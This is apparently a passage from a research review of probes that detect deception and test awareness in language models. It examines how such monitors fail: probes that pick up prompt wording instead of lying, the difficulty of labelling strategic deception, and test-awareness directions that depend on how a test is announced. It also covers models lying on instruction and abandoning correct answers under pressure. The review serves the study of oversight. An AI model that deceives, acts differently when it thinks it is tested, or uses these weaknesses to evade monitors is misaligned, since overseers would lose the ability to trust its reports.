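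Natarajan and colleagues propose writing a separate pair of prompts for each kind of deception, such as evasion or concealment. Choosing the best of the resulting probes for each set of test cases raised the average area from 0.689 to 0.797. Choosing probes after seeing the results inflates this score, but the choice was fairly stable. The best probe on one half of a set was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On artificial cases of known types, the matching probe ranked in the top three for only 8 of 16 types.

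### Two answers under the same prompt

Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They put roughly 100 questions to each of 15 characters, and the same questions to the ordinary assistant. The first author checked by hand that the characters' answers were false and the assistant's were true.

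In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could get everything right by recognising the prompt. In the second, both answers followed the character's prompt. The third checked whether a probe tracked truth or obedience. The user asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to rank the correct answer "(13)", which broke the formatting rule, as more truthful than the wrong answer "[11]", which followed it. The table gives areas under the curve for some of the probes in Llama 3.3 70B.

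| What the training labels came from | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The same kind of instruction, with the probe reading the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Whether the answer contradicts facts in the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
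| Whether a simple statement is true | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus questions where the instruction demands the false answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Two of the probes labelled by instruction fell below chance when the prompt no longer revealed the label, while those labelled by the answer hardly changed. But another instruction-labelled probe fell only from 0.921 to 0.824. Besides removing this clue, the second test puts truth and obedience in conflict. Under a flat-earther prompt, the true answer is unlikely and goes against the instruction, so a probe that partly tracks truth and partly tracks obedience can score near 0.5.

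The last row shows von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. They trained it on cases where truth and obedience conflict, so it was designed to do well on the third test, where its score is perfect. Its 0.976 on the characters is more impressive because the training data contained no such characters. They expect there are other confusions they haven't found. In a newer model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar ones but scored 0.171 on the characters.

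Jayabahu demonstrates a related confusion with a model trained to tell a secret value, 0 or 1, to an ally and the opposite value to a rival. A probe fitted to read the true value from conversations with the ally had an area under the ROC curve of 0.006 on conversations with the rival. With the ally, the true value and the value the model is supposed to give are identical, so the probe could have learned either, and its low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation recovered the true value perfectly, so the information was still there. That probe had about twice as many examples, and because the prompt states the value, it may only be reading a stored copy.

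### Whether a model told to lie is lying

Better training data would not settle which test cases are deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025), one of whose authors had also worked on the original probe, argues that researchers lack cases they can label with confidence. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Labelling it requires knowing what the model believes and wants.

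A false answer may be a trained reflex rather than an attempt to deceive. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may not be trying to influence what Alice believes. To tell the difference, a researcher has to change what the user seems to know and see whether the model adapts its answers.

A model may also be writing fiction. In one prompt from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent with reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing the agent's posture and voice. MASK would label this dishonest, but an author who writes a lying character isn't lying to the reader. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often answered that it was an AI safety researcher. The insider trading case, one of the original probe's successes,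 also gives the model a character to play.

Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. But telling the model to stop role-playing almost always worked with the MASK characters. If Gemini has accepted that it is Qwen, its false statement about itself is an honest mistake.

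Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems and find each useful but incomplete. Researchers could look for statements the model knows to be false and ignore its intentions, but they would still need to know its beliefs. They could also rely on the model's written reasoning, which is often clear enough in current models. But any deception the model doesn't write down would then be labelled honest, and a probe trained on these labels might only detect text about deceiving. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about models that carry out tasks, because their actions can contradict what they say. They accept that a probe trained on simple cases may work on strategic deception, but say nobody can yet test whether it does.

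Researchers can also train a false belief or a secret into a model and then have it lie about what it knows. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) warn that such models may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. They add tests of whether a trained-in belief carries over to new situations, and they report labelling errors in one existing set of deception cases.

Von Klinski and colleagues avoid the question of intention by defining a lie as an answer that contradicts what the ordinary assistant consistently says. They asked the assistant each question five times and dropped the questions it got wrong. Others can check the resulting labels, but the definition changes the concept, because a model that plays a flat-earther on request now counts as lying.

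### Texts that look like tests

Probes for test awareness have a similar problem with format. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026), a probe learned to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat requests in Llama-3.1-8B. When another model rewrote chat requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the layout rather than the formality.

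When Devbunova added rewritten requests and informal test material to the training data, the error on rewritten requests fell to 7.2%. The new probe also classified all the informal material as tests. But that material consisted of opening lines from a collection of dialogues, and an opening line doesn't reveal that it belongs to a benchmark. The probe may have learned only what that collection looks like. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as tests, although those prompts are meant for testing.

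Another approach keeps the task the same and changes only the text that announces a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic, and argues that this matching makes the probe unlikely to capture unrelated features. Matching removes the most obvious differences, but the researchers still have to choose the words that announce the test.

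### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much that choice matters. Noël wrote six introductions that announce a test and six that describe ordinary use, then placed each one before the same tasks. One test introduction describes a trial monitored by supervisors. The ordinary ones include a private chat and a job the model is halfway through. Each of the 36 pairs of one test and one ordinary introduction gives a difference-of-means direction.

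In ten models, two directions from the same pair of introductions but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.375. Noël attributes 27.3% of the variance in the directions to something common to all the pairs, 39.9% to the particular test introduction and 31.5% to the particular ordinary one.

The average of 0.375 includes directions that share one of their two introductions. If the shares simply add up, the similarity should be about 0.67 for directions with the same test introduction, 0.59 for those with the same ordinary one, and 0.27 for those with neither in common. Each direction has 5, 5 and 25 such partners among the other 35, so the average is

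$$\frac{5 \times 0.672 + 5 \times 0.588 + 25 \times 0.273}{35} = 0.375$$

which matches the reported figure. Two research groups that each write their own introductions would share neither, so they should expect a similarity of about 0.27, or an angle of 74 degrees.

This affects claims about whether larger models are more aware of being tested. Noël scored each direction by how well it separated 400 new texts, using the layer where the area under the curve was furthest from 0.5. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between score and model size was +0.94 when Noël contrasted the supervised trial with the half-finished job, and -0.82 when Noël contrasted it with the private chat. The correlation was positive for 21 of the 36 pairs and negative for 15. Two published studies report opposite signs, and both results lie within the range of these correlations.

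A correlation over four models is unreliable, but the effect of the wording is repeatable. When Noël split the 400 texts in half, the trends from the two halves had a correlation of 0.776. Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variation in the scores. With one pair of introductions, the reliability of a comparison between models was 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlimited texts would raise it only to 0.021, but unlimited introductions would raise it to 0.541. Noël estimates that a sound comparison needs about nine, if models really differ as much as the published scores suggest.

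Noël also tested whether the published scores were better than those of meaningless directions. One of the two studies, by Manek (2026), built its direction from 204 questions, each with two versions that differed in the answer letter. Noël randomly reversed the sign of each pair's difference before averaging, which is close to shuffling the labels, and kept everything else the same. The resulting directions scored between 70% and 116% of the published values. For the largest model, the published score was 0.190, while the meaningless directions averaged 0.203 or 0.220, depending on the prompt's layout.

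Meaningless directions can score this well because the 400 texts are easy to separate. Half are multiple-choice questions and half are real user requests. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an area under the curve of 0.993, against 0.515 with shuffled labels. When two sets differ in many ways, almost any direction separates them a little, and choosing the best layer raises the score further. Models may still recognise tests, and Noël doesn't deny this, but these scores are weak evidence for it.

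### Labels from the model's own answers

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, label exchanges by what the model does. They ask a trivia question and then object to the answer, for example with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The objections express plain doubt, appeal to an expert, express distress, or cite other people's opinions. When the model's first answer is right, the exchange is a flip if the model then commits to a wrong answer and a hold if it keeps the right one. The direction is the average difference between flips and holds on the same question, so differences in question difficulty can't produce it.

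Every exchange contains an objection, so the presence of pressure can't separate the two sets. People can also check the labels by reading the answers. A language model graded the answers, and one author relabelled 200 exchanges and agreed with the grader on 81% of them. In the most common disagreement, the grader marked an answer wrong that the author considered right. Running the tested model at lower numerical precision changed about one label in ten. These labels are far from perfect, but people can count their errors, which isn't yet possible for labels of intentions.

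Aamir and Bin Adil then removed the direction from the activations in three models and counted the flips again on new questions.

| Model | Area under the curve | Change in flips (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.632 | -2.1 | -5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | -2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.778 | -4.8 | -8.3 to -1.2 |

All three directions did better than directions fitted to shuffled labels, but only removing the one in Qwen-7B had a detectable effect, lowering the flip rate from 17.8% to 13.0%. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that accuracy predicts whether a direction matters to behaviour and that significance doesn't. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the interval for Qwen-1.5B includes a drop of 4.8 percentage points, so its direction may have had the same effect as the one in Qwen-7B. Llama-8B is better evidence that a significant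 direction can matter less, because its interval excludes an effect of that size. But the three models also differ in ways other than the accuracy of their directions, so accuracy may not explain why the effects differed.

Differences in the prompt can also affect the results of this design. The researchers used each kind of objection once per question, so in all 1,499 pairs, the flip and the hold on the same question followed different kinds of objection. The direction may therefore partly encode the difference between, say, doubt and distress. As a check, Aamir and Bin Adil computed a separate direction within each kind of objection. The similarities between these directions were all positive, which suggests that they share something beyond the wording, but the lowest in Qwen-7B was only 0.10.

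Choosing different examples cannot completely remove this problem, because the researchers record the activations just before the model replies. At that point the activations depend only on the prompt, so two examples with different activations must have different prompts. Jayabahu faced the same limit. An analyst can reduce the problem by using many wordings and making each equally common among flips and holds.

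A flip also doesn't show whether the model gave in or was persuaded. Calling it "capitulation" adds an interpretation to the label, much as "proneness to anxiety" added one to sweating palms in Cronbach and Meehl's example. But the difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether an objection will make the model abandon a correct answer.
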